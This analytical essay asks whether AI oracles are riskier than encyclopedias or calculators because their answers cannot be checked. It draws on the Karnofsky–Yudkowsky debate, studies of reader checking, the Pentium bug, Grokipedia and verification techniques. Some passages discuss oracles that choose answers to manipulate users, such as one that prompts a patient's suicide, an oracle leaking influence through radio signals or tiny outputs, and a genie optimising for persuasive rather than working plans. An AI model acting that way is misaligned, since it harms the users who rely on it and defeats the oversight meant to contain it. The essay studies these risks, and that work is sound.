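# Whether unverifiable answers, rather than agency, make an AI oracle riskier than a reference work

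## The claim to be judged: an oracle is not just a better encyclopedia

An AI oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. It does not send emails, trade shares or steer vehicles, and the reader decides what to do with its answers. *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes the oracle as a recurring proposal for using a superhuman AI safely. Bostrom compared oracles with genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Oracles appeal mostly because they are the most modest of these designs.

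A reference work is a source that people consult for settled information or routine results, such as an encyclopedia, a tide table or a pocket calculator. People have long used these sources, which only answer questions, and few worry about them. This raises the question of whether an oracle would be anything more than a very good reference work. Some sceptics say it would, because every answer an oracle gives is an action in the world. Others, or sometimes the same people, say it would because nobody could check its answers. These are separate reasons, and one could be sound even if the other is not.

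### Is an answer an action?

The argument for calling an answer an action is that it changes what a reader believes, which changes what the reader does, so the system affects the world through the reader. A commenter on AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay against the oracle proposal, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), wrote that an oracle does have actuators, the parts through which a machine affects its surroundings, because its advice serves as them. pedrochaves and colleagues report a similar view, that the questions and answers of any oracle with its own goals connect it to the world, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could have a deep impact even through such a narrow channel.

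Having effects through a reader is not a reason to fear oracles in particular, because reference works and simple tools have such effects too. A hiker reads in an encyclopedia that a mushroom is edible and eats it. A nurse works out a dose on a calculator and sets the pump to match. If such effects are enough to make something an actor, then the encyclopedia and the calculator are actors too, and so is a road sign.

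On a stronger reading, "Every answer is an action" means that an oracle has agency, in that it chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. A calculator doesn't, since it shows the same quotient whether the nurse is about to use it well or badly. Anyone who relies on this reading has to show that an oracle does have agency, and the fact that people act on its text doesn't show that. It is easy to slip from the weak reading, which sounds obvious, to this alarming one without noticing.

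Yudkowsky did offer an argument for something like the strong reading in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He wrote that an oracle must pick a right answer from a vast space of possible responses, and that a process that hits so small a target needs a goal in order to decide how to think. By itself, this argument has the same problem as before. An eight-digit calculator also displays one of a hundred million numbers by following a fixed procedure, and nobody thinks it has intentions toward the user. His oracle must also plan how to acquire knowledge and improve its own code, which makes it more reasonable to say it has a goal. Still, a goal of finding correct answers is different from a goal of changing what people do with them.

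### Google Maps, and answers taken on faith

The best-known exchange on the subject took place in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had looked into the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

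Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. He wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. He granted that one could fit a utility function (a numerical score that a system acts to maximise) to the behaviour of Google Maps. But one could do that with any behaviour, so it is no evidence that the program has a goal, and a program without a goal has no reason to trick its user.

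Karnofsky had worked the idea out a year earlier in correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Once people knew how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers overtook them almost immediately, without rewriting their own code, by running a procedure that people understood on faster and more reliable hardware. Karnofsky suggested that prediction might advance the same way. His proposed program would turn the user's request into a measure of success, predict the outcome of each possible action, and report the action that scored best. He thought only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that this was the step that worried him, and neither of them spent much time on the reporting step.

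One passage of Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) takes up the step that Karnofsky had treated as a matter of a good interface. It gives two examples of answers that "you'd have to take on faith". In the first, the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move. If the player asks why, the only full answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has rated by a rule of thumb. In the second, an oracle produces a DNA sequence and the claim that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People cannot even verify for themselves that the chain of amino acids will fold into the promised shape.

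The two examples involve different problems. The chess player has a reason that is complete but far too long to read. A wrong move loses a game, and a second chess program could give another opinion in seconds. The cancer patient's problem is finding out whether the claim is true. A laboratory could, at some expense, make the protein and determine its shape, but it would then know only that the protein folds, not whether it cures anything or what else it does in a human body. So "on faith" covers both an answer whose reasons nobody can follow and an answer whose truth nobody can establish beforehand. More important here, neither example requires a system that is trying to deceive anyone. The player cannot follow the reasons for Deep Blue's move even though Deep Blue is on the player's side.

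Karnofsky's example of Google Maps favours his case because its users can judge the output. They know some of the streets, can see the route on the map, and will have driven it within the hour. Users who can't check a tool's output this way have to rely much more on the promised user-friendly summary. *Tools versus agents* considers plans that amount to a list of commands for somebody to type. It argues that people comparing such plans depend on the tool's own summaries of them, so the ability to summarise well is nearly the whole problem. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a thread that reposted the passage about tools, expressed the worry in a joke about a user who asks for peace on earth. The tool's report is an instruction to press Enter, and two years later there are only crickets.

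Yudkowsky then considered the obvious fix, requiring that the plan be understandable, but his objection to it raised a different worry. He borrowed a case from a reader, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will soon die, unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The answer is easy to understand. The harm comes from selection, the process that picks one answer from the possible ones. This answer was picked because of what the patient would do on reading it. That is a worry about agency, and it would remain however intelligent the users were. Yudkowsky raises both worries within a few lines of his 2012 reply but does not say how much of the danger comes from each.

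Some participants in the debate thought an oracle without agency left little to worry about. pedrochaves and colleagues summarise a classification by Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director at the time of Karnofsky's post, who drew on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. The classification treats a question-answerer without goals as a calculator of outputs from inputs, not as an AI. The AI researcher Shane Legg had defended a similar view in the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*. He imagined a system that combines everything it receives into one enormous probability distribution, which people then consult. The system has no subgoals and doesn't try to do anything. He called it a very fancy version of GZIP, a file-compression program (good compression and good prediction are equivalent).

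Yet Legg accepted that his machine would be dangerous once people were involved, and Karnofsky told Tallinn that his would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would help its users get whatever they wanted. Legg's example was someone who alters the machine so that it collects its own data, and Karnofsky feared a user who sets out to control the world. The argument that an oracle is riskier than a reference work even without agency is about a user neither discussed at length, a well-meaning one who asks a decent question, gets an answer nobody can judge, and follows it.

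### Four properties that come apart

People who describe answers as "taken on faith" tend to confuse four questions: whether people can check an answer, whether it is novel, whether they understand it, and whether an agent produced it. These questions are easy to tell apart in ordinary life.

An answer is checkable if its user, or someone the user has reason to trust, can find out at acceptable cost whether it is right. That does not require understanding, in the sense of seeing why the answer is right. Yudkowsky's reply happens to contain a fine example, though he used it to show how much original research good planning can take. By his account it took some thirty years of work before a computer program could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A child who receives such a solution on a slip of paper can check it by turning the cube and looking at the faces, and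 will have no idea why it works. (Whether a still shorter solution exists is another question, and turning the cube will not settle it.)

A novel answer is one that no independent source already contains. Calculators routinely produce novel answers, for example when someone multiplies two ten-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. This worries no one, because a second calculator can confirm the product. An answer that isn't novel may still be impossible to check, as with a rumour that a whole village has already heard.

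A reader can fully understand a claim and still have no way to check it. For example, an old family Bible gives the hour at which a great-grandmother was born. Every reader knows what the entry means and how someone came to write it there, but everyone who could confirm it is dead.

A salesman who mentions that a kettle is half price this week chooses that remark for its effect on the customer. The customer understands it, has already read it in the window, and can check it against the price tag. The salesman is fully an agent here, but the customer can prevent any harm by looking at the tag.

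An oracle might therefore need one of these properties, or a particular combination of them, to be dangerous. The verification gap is the distance between what a system can produce and what people can check before they act on it. Reliance is acting on an answer without checking it. An oracle could open a wide verification gap without any agency, and the dispute is over whether that is enough to make it dangerous.

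### The argument in five steps

The steps below give the full answer to those who compare oracles with encyclopedias. Each step needs its own kind of evidence.

1. People can check a reference work's answers, and those answers are not novel. This is a claim about existing books and devices, and their history can test it: how errors in them came to light, who found them, and how often anybody looked. The ten-digit product already shows that "not novel" will not do for calculators as it stands. "Routine" may be nearer the mark.

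2. These features are part of the reason why reference works are safe. Here the evidence has to be comparative. If reference works that nobody could easily check have done no more harm than the others, then something else keeps readers safe, perhaps the low stakes of most questions or the absence of anyone steering the answers.

3. A superhuman oracle's answers lack both features. Some of the evidence is mathematical, since for certain problems it is far easier to check a solution than to find one. The rest comes from looking at what AI systems actually produce. The verdict probably differs from one kind of question to the next, as it does between a solved cube and a cure for cancer.

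4. People will act on the answers anyway. Of the five claims this is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers can give people advice that they have no means of checking, make some of it wrong, and count how many follow it.

5. So an oracle is not safe in the way that a reference work is, whether or not it is an agent. This is an inference, and the way to test an inference is to look for a counterexample, here a source of novel and uncheckable answers on which people rely without coming to harm. The last clause needs a test of its own, which is to imagine the verification gap unchanged and the agency gone, and to ask how much of the danger is left.

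Someone who accepts all five steps has agreed only that an oracle lacks one familiar protection, the user's ability to check its answers. To show that an oracle is dangerous, one must also show that nothing else takes the place of that protection. Airline passengers cannot check the design of the wing as readers can check an atlas, but other protections keep them safe.

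## What makes an encyclopedia or a calculator safe to rely on

The first step of the argument is that people can check a reference work's answers and that those answers aren't new. Wikipedia has made both features rules for its editors. Under its verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that an article's contents weren't made up. Editors must therefore be able to attribute everything to a reliable published source, and they must cite one for every quotation and for any statement that someone is likely to challenge. Even an editor who is certain that something is true must leave it out until a reliable source has published it.

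Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, editors may not add facts or ideas that have no reliable published source, or combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Simple calculations are exempt, so an editor may work out someone's age from two dates even if nobody has published the result. The first step of the argument holds only if calculators get the same exemption, because their results are often new but routine.

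Both policies concern what a reader could do, and neither requires anyone to do it. A statement that nobody is likely to challenge doesn't even need a citation, as long as a source for it exists somewhere. But a source offers no protection if nobody opens it. If being checkable is part of what makes reference works safe, which is the second step of the argument, then somebody has to check them.

### The individual user seldom checks

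Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, measured how often readers follow a citation to its source. They logged clicks on references in the English Wikipedia. Their main data cover about 1.5 billion page views, a one-in-three sample of traffic over four weeks in the spring of 2019. On articles with at least one linked reference, readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Articles cited 24 million distinct web addresses, and 93% of those received no click during the month.

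Even these low figures probably overstate how often readers check an article's claims. Piccardi and colleagues compared short and long articles of similar topic and popularity, and found a click rate of 0.68% for the short ones and 0.27% for the long ones. In 120,000 articles that had grown over six months, they found that readers clicked less on the longer version of the same article. Poor-quality articles also drew more clicks than good ones. They interpret this to mean that people turn to the references mostly when the article doesn't contain what they came for, as when someone opens an obituary to learn more about an actor rather than to check the article.

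The count probably missed some checking. One reference in five has no link. Desktop readers opened the text of a footnote in 1.4% of page views, and some may have been satisfied to see that it named a good newspaper. Others may have compared the article with another website, which Wikipedia's logs would not show. More important, Piccardi and colleagues excluded all activity by Wikipedia's editors because they wanted to study readers, and editors are the people most likely to open a source to see whether it supports the text.

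Readers may skip checking a source only to save the minute or two it takes. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested people on answers that many of them could have checked in their heads. They told 240 undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program, and gave them six arithmetic problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the students, the calculator added 15% to the right answer on the third and fifth problems. Some students got word problems and others got bare sums. In the word problems, the inflated answers made a grandmother born in 1942 60 years old in 1994, instead of 52, and put a tuition bill of $6,766 for 12 credit hours at $648 an hour, instead of about $564.

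LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the sum or overrode the calculator with the right answer. Among those who had used the calculator, 20 of 94 were suspicious of the age and 8 of 109 were suspicious of the division. Only 4 of the 120 students with a faulty calculator mentioned any doubts at the end. If a glance at the screen counts as a check, its miss rate (the share of bad answers it let through) was 79% for the age and 93% for the division.

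An extra 15% is easy to overlook, so LaCour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students at another university and raised the error to 120%. Of 87 students, 53 were suspicious when the grandmother's age came out at about 114, but only 16 of 110 were suspicious of the division. On new problems, 42 of 72 students were suspicious when the calculator showed a negative number for −9 times −7, but only 26 of 99 were when it showed 3.45 for 0.5 times 0.9. In a third round, the researchers offered gift cards to some of the best performers. Maths scores were higher than before, but suspicion did not rise significantly.

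Students with a better grasp of numbers were more likely to notice that something was wrong, though they used the calculator just as much as the others. Putting the problems in story form also helped students notice large errors. Students who grew suspicious got the same false result however often they retyped the sum. Repeating a sum on the same calculator can reveal a typing mistake, but finding a fault in the calculator requires working the sum by hand or on a second calculator.

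These students were working for course credit and had nothing at stake, so a pilot or a pharmacist might check more carefully. They also had years of experience with calculators that worked, which gave them good reason to trust this one. Trust in an AI's answers would need separate experiments. But the results of the two studies are similar enough, across very different tasks, to rule out the idea that reference works are safe mainly because users check each answer. Users don't do that even when it would take only a few seconds.

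### One checker can protect everybody

An encyclopedia gives all its readers the same entry, and every working calculator gives the same answer to the same division. So when one person finds a mistake, everyone else has been getting the same mistake, and the correction also reaches people who never checked.

If one reader in a thousand would notice and report a certain mistake in an encyclopedia entry, the chance that at least one of *n* readers reports it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.1% for a single reader but more than 99% for 5,000. The next reader will then very probably find a corrected entry without having to check anything, assuming that someone acts on reports.

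The calculation also shows the limits of shared checking. Most encyclopedia entries don't have 5,000 readers. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that about 83% of Wikipedia's articles had fewer than 300 views in the four weeks they studied, and with 300 readers the chance of a report falls to about 26%. That chance rises as a neglected article collects more readers over time, but it stays at zero if no reader can recognise the mistake. The calculation assumes that readers are independent of one another, so it overstates the chance of a report if they all learned the subject from the same wrong textbook.

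To notice an error, a reader usually needs something to compare the answer with. Someone who knows a town will see that the encyclopedia has put it on the wrong river, and anyone else can check an atlas. Answers that are not novel are easier to check, because other people have already published the same facts in independent sources. Whoever finds the mistake must then be able to tell other readers. An error can be found without becoming public, as a famous fault in a computer chip shows.

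### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The work took an enormous number of very precise divisions. That spring he added a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor to the machines he was using, and in June he noticed inconsistencies in his results. He spent the next four months ruling out his own program, the compiler that translated it, and the rest of the computer's hardware. By 19 October he was sure the fault was in the processor. When it divided 1 by 824,633,702,441, only the first several digits of the answer were right. Older Intel processors did the same division correctly.

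The Pentium worked out each quotient digit by digit, using a table inside the chip to choose the next one. A few of the table's entries were missing, but most divisions never needed them, so the chip could run for a long time without a mistake. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would give a wrong answer, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet one every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers and was also developing rival chips, estimated one every 24 days for a heavy user. The estimates differed so widely because IBM assumed far more divisions per day, and because the numbers people really use are not random. Most of the mistakes were also small. By working out how the chip must be dividing, the engineer Tim Coe found one of the worst cases, in which 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came to 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

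Intel's engineers had already found the flaw that summer. The company was preparing a corrected chip but had not told its customers. Nicely reported the error to Intel on 24 October, got no useful answer, and on 30 October wrote to several colleagues asking them to try the division on their machines. His message soon reached online forums, where other people confirmed the error. The trade press reported the story in early November, and television did later that month. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed exact arithmetic. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping its Pentium computers. Eight days later Intel promised a replacement to anyone who asked, and the affair cost the company $475 million.

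Millions of people were protected from a faulty chip because Thomas Nicely, a mathematician they had never heard of, noticed its division errors. His discovery applied to all of them because every affected chip had the same gaps in its table. Anyone who doubted him could type in one division, see the same wrong digits within seconds, and compare them with the result from an older computer. Nicely did more divisions than most people and cared about digits that most people never look at. A spreadsheet user who met the fault would almost certainly have noticed nothing odd.

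Shared checking was slow, however. The Pentium had been on sale for more than a year and a half before the public heard of the fault. The people who used it in the meantime were safe, as far as anyone knows, because the errors were rare and small. Even in this textbook case of one checker protecting everybody, safety depended partly on luck and low stakes. If a wrong answer does harm that nobody can undo, shared checking helps only the people who come afterwards. Intel also knew about the fault before Nicely did, and the public would not have been warned if he had been less stubborn.

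### A true answer can still be dangerous

Checking protects people from false answers, but not from someone using a true answer to do harm. An entry that repeats well-known facts adds little to this second danger. If an encyclopedia explains which household chemicals are poisonous when mixed, a would-be poisoner learns only what the labels on the bottles already warned about. New information may add more to the danger, and checking that it is true does not reduce it.

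The best-known legal dispute on the point is *United States v. Progressive*. In March 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer without access to secret documents. He had pieced his account together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on a law under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

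The magazine argued largely that none of this was new. Its evidence included an article on the hydrogen bomb in the *Encyclopedia Americana* by Edward Teller, one of the weapon's inventors. If Teller's account was in any good public library, the defence argued, Morland could hardly be giving away a secret. The government replied that the danger lay in combining ideas that had never appeared together before, even if some were public. Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction. He found that Morland's article contained important concepts that were not public, although he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide.

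Nobody in the case suggested that the article would be safer if readers could confirm it. The government was worried because it thought Morland had got the important things right, and by going to court it gave readers a reason to think so too. This rough check makes an article more useful to someone with bad intentions because it saves them from wasting effort on a mistake.

Both sides could cite the encyclopedia because they disagreed about what counted as new. The defence held that an article was not new if its parts were already in print, while the government held that a new combination of old parts was new. Wikipedia's editors take the government's view, though for unrelated reasons. Their ban on original research extends to new conclusions drawn from published sources. An oracle that combined scattered research to answer a question would be doing what those editors may not do.

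No higher court decided the case. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information as Morland's article, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. Once the information was available elsewhere, an order against one magazine could no longer achieve much. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

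The second step of the argument is therefore true but narrower than it first looked. Being checkable helps protect users from mistakes, provided that somebody checks the answers and tells the other users. It doesn't protect third parties whom a correct answer puts at risk. Their safety depends on the answer already being widely known, or on its readers being unwilling or unable to use it to cause harm.

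### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that an AI writes

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, and its language model Grok writes and revises the entries. Grokipedia keeps several of the old protections. All readers see the same text, and entries have citations. Readers can't edit an entry, but they can suggest a correction through a form, and each entry has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes.

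Much of the content wasn't new either, at least at launch. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly the whole launch version, about 884,000 entries, and compared it with Wikipedia. Of these entries, 56% carried a notice that their content came from Wikipedia, and those were very close to the originals.

Copying limits novelty, but it also removes an independent source. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Wikipedia's entry on a power station in West Bengal contained the error "Commissioned on 1996", and that Grokipedia's entry contained it too. A reader who checked that date in Grokipedia would not have got independent confirmation. Chatbots can also repeat Grokipedia's mistakes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, mention a count of roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers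 of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Someone who checks a Grokipedia entry by asking a chatbot may therefore get an answer based on that same entry.

Where Grok wrote more freely, its sources were worse by Wikipedia's standards. Wikipedia's editors list websites they consider unreliable and blacklist the worst. Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of Grokipedia's entries, against 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. Among entries without the notice about Wikipedia, where Grok wrote more freely, the share was 11.7%, against 0.9% for the matching articles. Wikipedia can be expected to do well by its own editors' list, and Triedman works part-time for an arm of the Wikimedia organisation, but ratings from outside Wikipedia pointed the same way. Blacklisted sites made up only about 0.1% of all Grokipedia's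 citations.

Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert have since updated the comparison in *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) with data from September 2026. They matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per thousand words, and Wikipedia 34.0. The share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated material, such as forum comments and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis had earlier counted more academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. Their count is a reason not to treat the gap as fixed, though it doesn't refute the later result, because it used a different measure and a different set of entries.

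Neither team tested whether the entries were accurate, and a blog post can be right where a journal is wrong. But their figures suggest that checking Grokipedia takes more work, because it has fewer footnotes to follow, and a footnote that leads to an anonymous comment provides weaker support than one that leads to a scholarly book.

Bill Adair, the journalist who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, was well placed to check Grokipedia's entry about him. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in the entry, seven of which Grok seemed to have made up. Another Grokipedia entry merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. He found no errors in his Wikipedia article, but it was also much shorter, at 700 words compared with Grokipedia's 5,600. One man's biography is a tiny sample. Both Grokipedia entries,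 however, were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A reader who sees that label has less reason to check the entry, even though the same model wrote the text and checked it.

Correction has been the weakest part of Grokipedia's system. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 entries with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to record the undisputed fact that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Before the halt, Grokipedia had accepted about three quarters of factual corrections, often within minutes. The public log had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted corrections as rejected, even where the new wording seemed to be in the text. Readers kept reporting mistakes, but for months their reports did not protect anyone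 from those mistakes. On Wikipedia, a reader who spots an error can usually correct it immediately, and the article's history shows everyone what changed.

Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. According to Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish news report, Grokipedia accepted a suggestion from the technology site The Verge to add a video game's release date, though the sources for its Honolulu entry had last been checked about seven months before. None of these authors measured whether Grokipedia's readers come to more harm than Wikipedia's, and the second step of the argument depends on that comparison. But the case shows that an encyclopedia can lose much of its protection even when it contains nothing beyond human understanding and the system that writes it has no plan to mislead.

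Critics could check Grokipedia because its text is public. Triedman and Mantzarlis could download all of it, and Adair could look himself up. When someone asks an oracle a private question, perhaps nobody else will ever read the answer, and only that person can check it unless they share it.

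## How to test whether an answer can be checked

The third step of the argument is that people cannot check a superhuman oracle's answers. That probably depends on the question, so the claim is best judged one answer at a time, using a fairly simple procedure.

The first step is to write down the exact claim. "This is a good bridge" is too vague to fail a check, so the claim should be more like "this bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry". The second step is to ask for a certificate, which is extra material, such as a proof or a pair of factors, that makes the answer easy to check. The third is to compare the work of checking the answer with the work of finding it. If the two are about equal, anyone who needed an oracle to find the answer probably can't check it. The last step is to estimate how often the check misses errors, first for accidental errors and then for errors that somebody has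 chosen because they get past the check.

Checking an answer can take very little work. LaCour and colleagues' rigged calculator gave $648 for $6,766 divided by 12. Anyone could show this was wrong without a certificate, because 12 times 648 is 7,776, not 6,766. Apart from rounding errors, this check catches every wrong quotient, whether it comes from a fault or from deliberate tampering.

### Two factors, a product, a matrix and a chess move

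In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of prime numbers that included 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this number isn't prime, using a method that gives no factors. According to a story the mathematician E. T. Bell liked to tell, Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting in 1903, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got Mersenne's number, and sat down without a word. Bell added that finding the factors had taken Cole three years of Sundays.

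The claim here is that the number has these two factors, and the factors are their own certificate. Multiplying them by hand takes 108 one-digit multiplications and some careful adding up. Finding them is much harder. Every factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 134, but even with that shortcut, someone who tries the candidates in order has to get through more than 1.4 million of them before reaching the smaller factor. If the multiplication is right, the miss rate is zero, and it stays at zero if the person who supplied the factors is a liar. (The multiplication doesn't show that the two factors are themselves prime. They are, but that is a separate claim and needs its own check.)

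Casting out nines, an old bookkeeper's check on multiplication, is much weaker. To check that 47 × 83 = 3901, a bookkeeper adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. Both 47 and 83 give 11 and then 2, and 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of 3901 add up to 13 and then 4, so the answer passes. The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. It therefore misses any error that is a multiple of nine, or about one random error in nine.

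Bookkeepers don't make random errors, though. They often swap two digits, writing 3910 for 3901, and casting out nines misses every such swap because the sum of the digits stays the same. A similar test with elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, catches 3910. Together the two tests miss only about one random error in 99. But someone who wants to cheat can choose an answer that is wrong by 99, such as 4000, which passes both tests.

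Freivalds' test does much better against cheats. Suppose a computing service returns a matrix (a table of numbers), C, and claims that it is the product of two other matrices, A and B, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The schoolbook method of multiplying matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and checking C by repeating the work takes just as many. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check. The checker tosses a coin for each of *n* places to get a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the column, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by the original column. If C is right, the last two results agree. Each of these three multiplications takes only about *n*² steps.

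If C is wrong, at least one of its entries is wrong. If every coin toss is fixed except the one for that entry's column, changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. A round therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the service returns 51 instead of 50, the column (1, 0) gives 19 and 43 both ways and misses the error. The column (0, 1) catches it, because it gives 22 and 50 one way and 22 and 51 the other.

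Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows, those rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. The limit on the miss rate holds for every wrong C, so an adversary who must choose the error before the coin tosses can't exceed it. An adversary who knew the column would be (1, 0) could hide any error in the second column of C.

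A low miss rate matters even if nobody is cheating. Suppose a system generates a thousand candidate answers, only one of which is right, and passes on whatever survives a check. If the errors were random, casting out nines would let through the right answer and about 111 wrong ones, so the user would almost always get a wrong answer. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test would let a wrong answer through in fewer than one in a thousand such batches.

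"This is the best chess move" has no short certificate in general. It means that no other move leads to a better result if both sides play perfectly, so a full justification has to cover every alternative and every reply. Some narrower claims about chess are easy to check. To show that a move forces checkmate in three, a program can list one answer to each possible reply, and with 30 replies at each turn that makes at most 900 lines of play. The same kind of certificate for a checkmate in 40 moves could have more lines than anyone could store. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to solve chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Because their theorem is about ever larger boards, it doesn't rule out a short certificate on the ordinary one, but nobody has found one for a typical position in the middle of a game.

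A second chess program will catch many blunders. But nobody can calculate how many it misses in such positions, because there is no list of correct moves to compare it with, and both programs may miss the same ones. A player may still trust a program because it wins all its games, but its record doesn't show whether this particular move is right.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Mathematical proofs look like the ideal certificate because they can be extremely hard to find, but a simple program can check them if they are written in a formal language. Yudkowsky used this in a dialogue between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions must be fairly safe, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it might not be. When Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, Bob points out that it might still influence radio signals leaving the chamber. When she limits its answers to a few bits,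 enough to choose between two policies, he replies that even this could steer the future.

Alice's last proposal is an AI that outputs only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs use the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. They go into a verifier that outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

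When people choose a theorem for an AI to prove, a program can check the proof and output only a 1 if it is valid, or a 0 if there is no valid proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the motives of the system that produced it. The proof also can't persuade or mislead anyone, because nobody reads it. The AI decides only whether to supply a proof. A 1 shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but a 0 is much less informative, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or held one back.

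Bob complains that such an oracle is useless for his purposes. Alice thinks it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob answers that in AI research, most of the work is thinking up the theorems, and researchers hardly ever know exactly which one they need. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. This worries Bob again, because an AI that proposes theorems about how to build other AIs has many more ways to influence what people build.

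The verifier can't help with this, because it checks only whether each theorem is true. Suppose the AI proves that a machine design will never exceed its power limit. The proof may be flawless, and people may build the machine because of it, even though the theorem doesn't rule out harmful properties that nobody thought to test for. People who choose a theorem themselves at least know why they wanted it, but if the AI chooses, the proof doesn't show why it picked that truth out of all the others.

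### Questions whose answers come with evidence

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a looser restriction in *The NP genie*. (NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.) His genie can answer only by pointing, in at most 1,000 characters of plain English, to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person without trust in the genie. Aaronson would ask it where to find the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 and intact dinosaur DNA, and where to point a radio telescope to get irrefutable evidence of extraterrestrial life. He would also ask for a sketch of a solution to a famous unsolved problem, from which experts could work out the full proof.

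These questions show that certificates exist well outside mathematics. If the genie gives the coordinates of a wreck in the ocean, a ship's crew can go there and check the serial numbers on the wreck's parts. This is expensive, but far cheaper than searching the whole ocean.

Commenters on Aaronson's post soon found difficult cases. Aaronson had also wanted the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and Ernest Davis asked how anyone would verify that a set of remains really was the Ark. Another commenter wanted winning lottery numbers, which can be checked conclusively, but only after the draw. That delay hardly matters for a lottery ticket, since a wrong answer costs only the price of the ticket, but it would matter a great deal for a prediction about whether a new drug is safe to swallow.

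Noah Stephens-Davidowitz raised a more serious problem: people are poor verifiers. Someone might ask the genie for a plan to stop climate change that humanity would expect to work. The genie would then search for plans that sound good to people, which are not necessarily plans that would work. He suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is bad. That would probably help, but it relies on the same human judges, and he still expected an adversarial oracle to do more harm than good.

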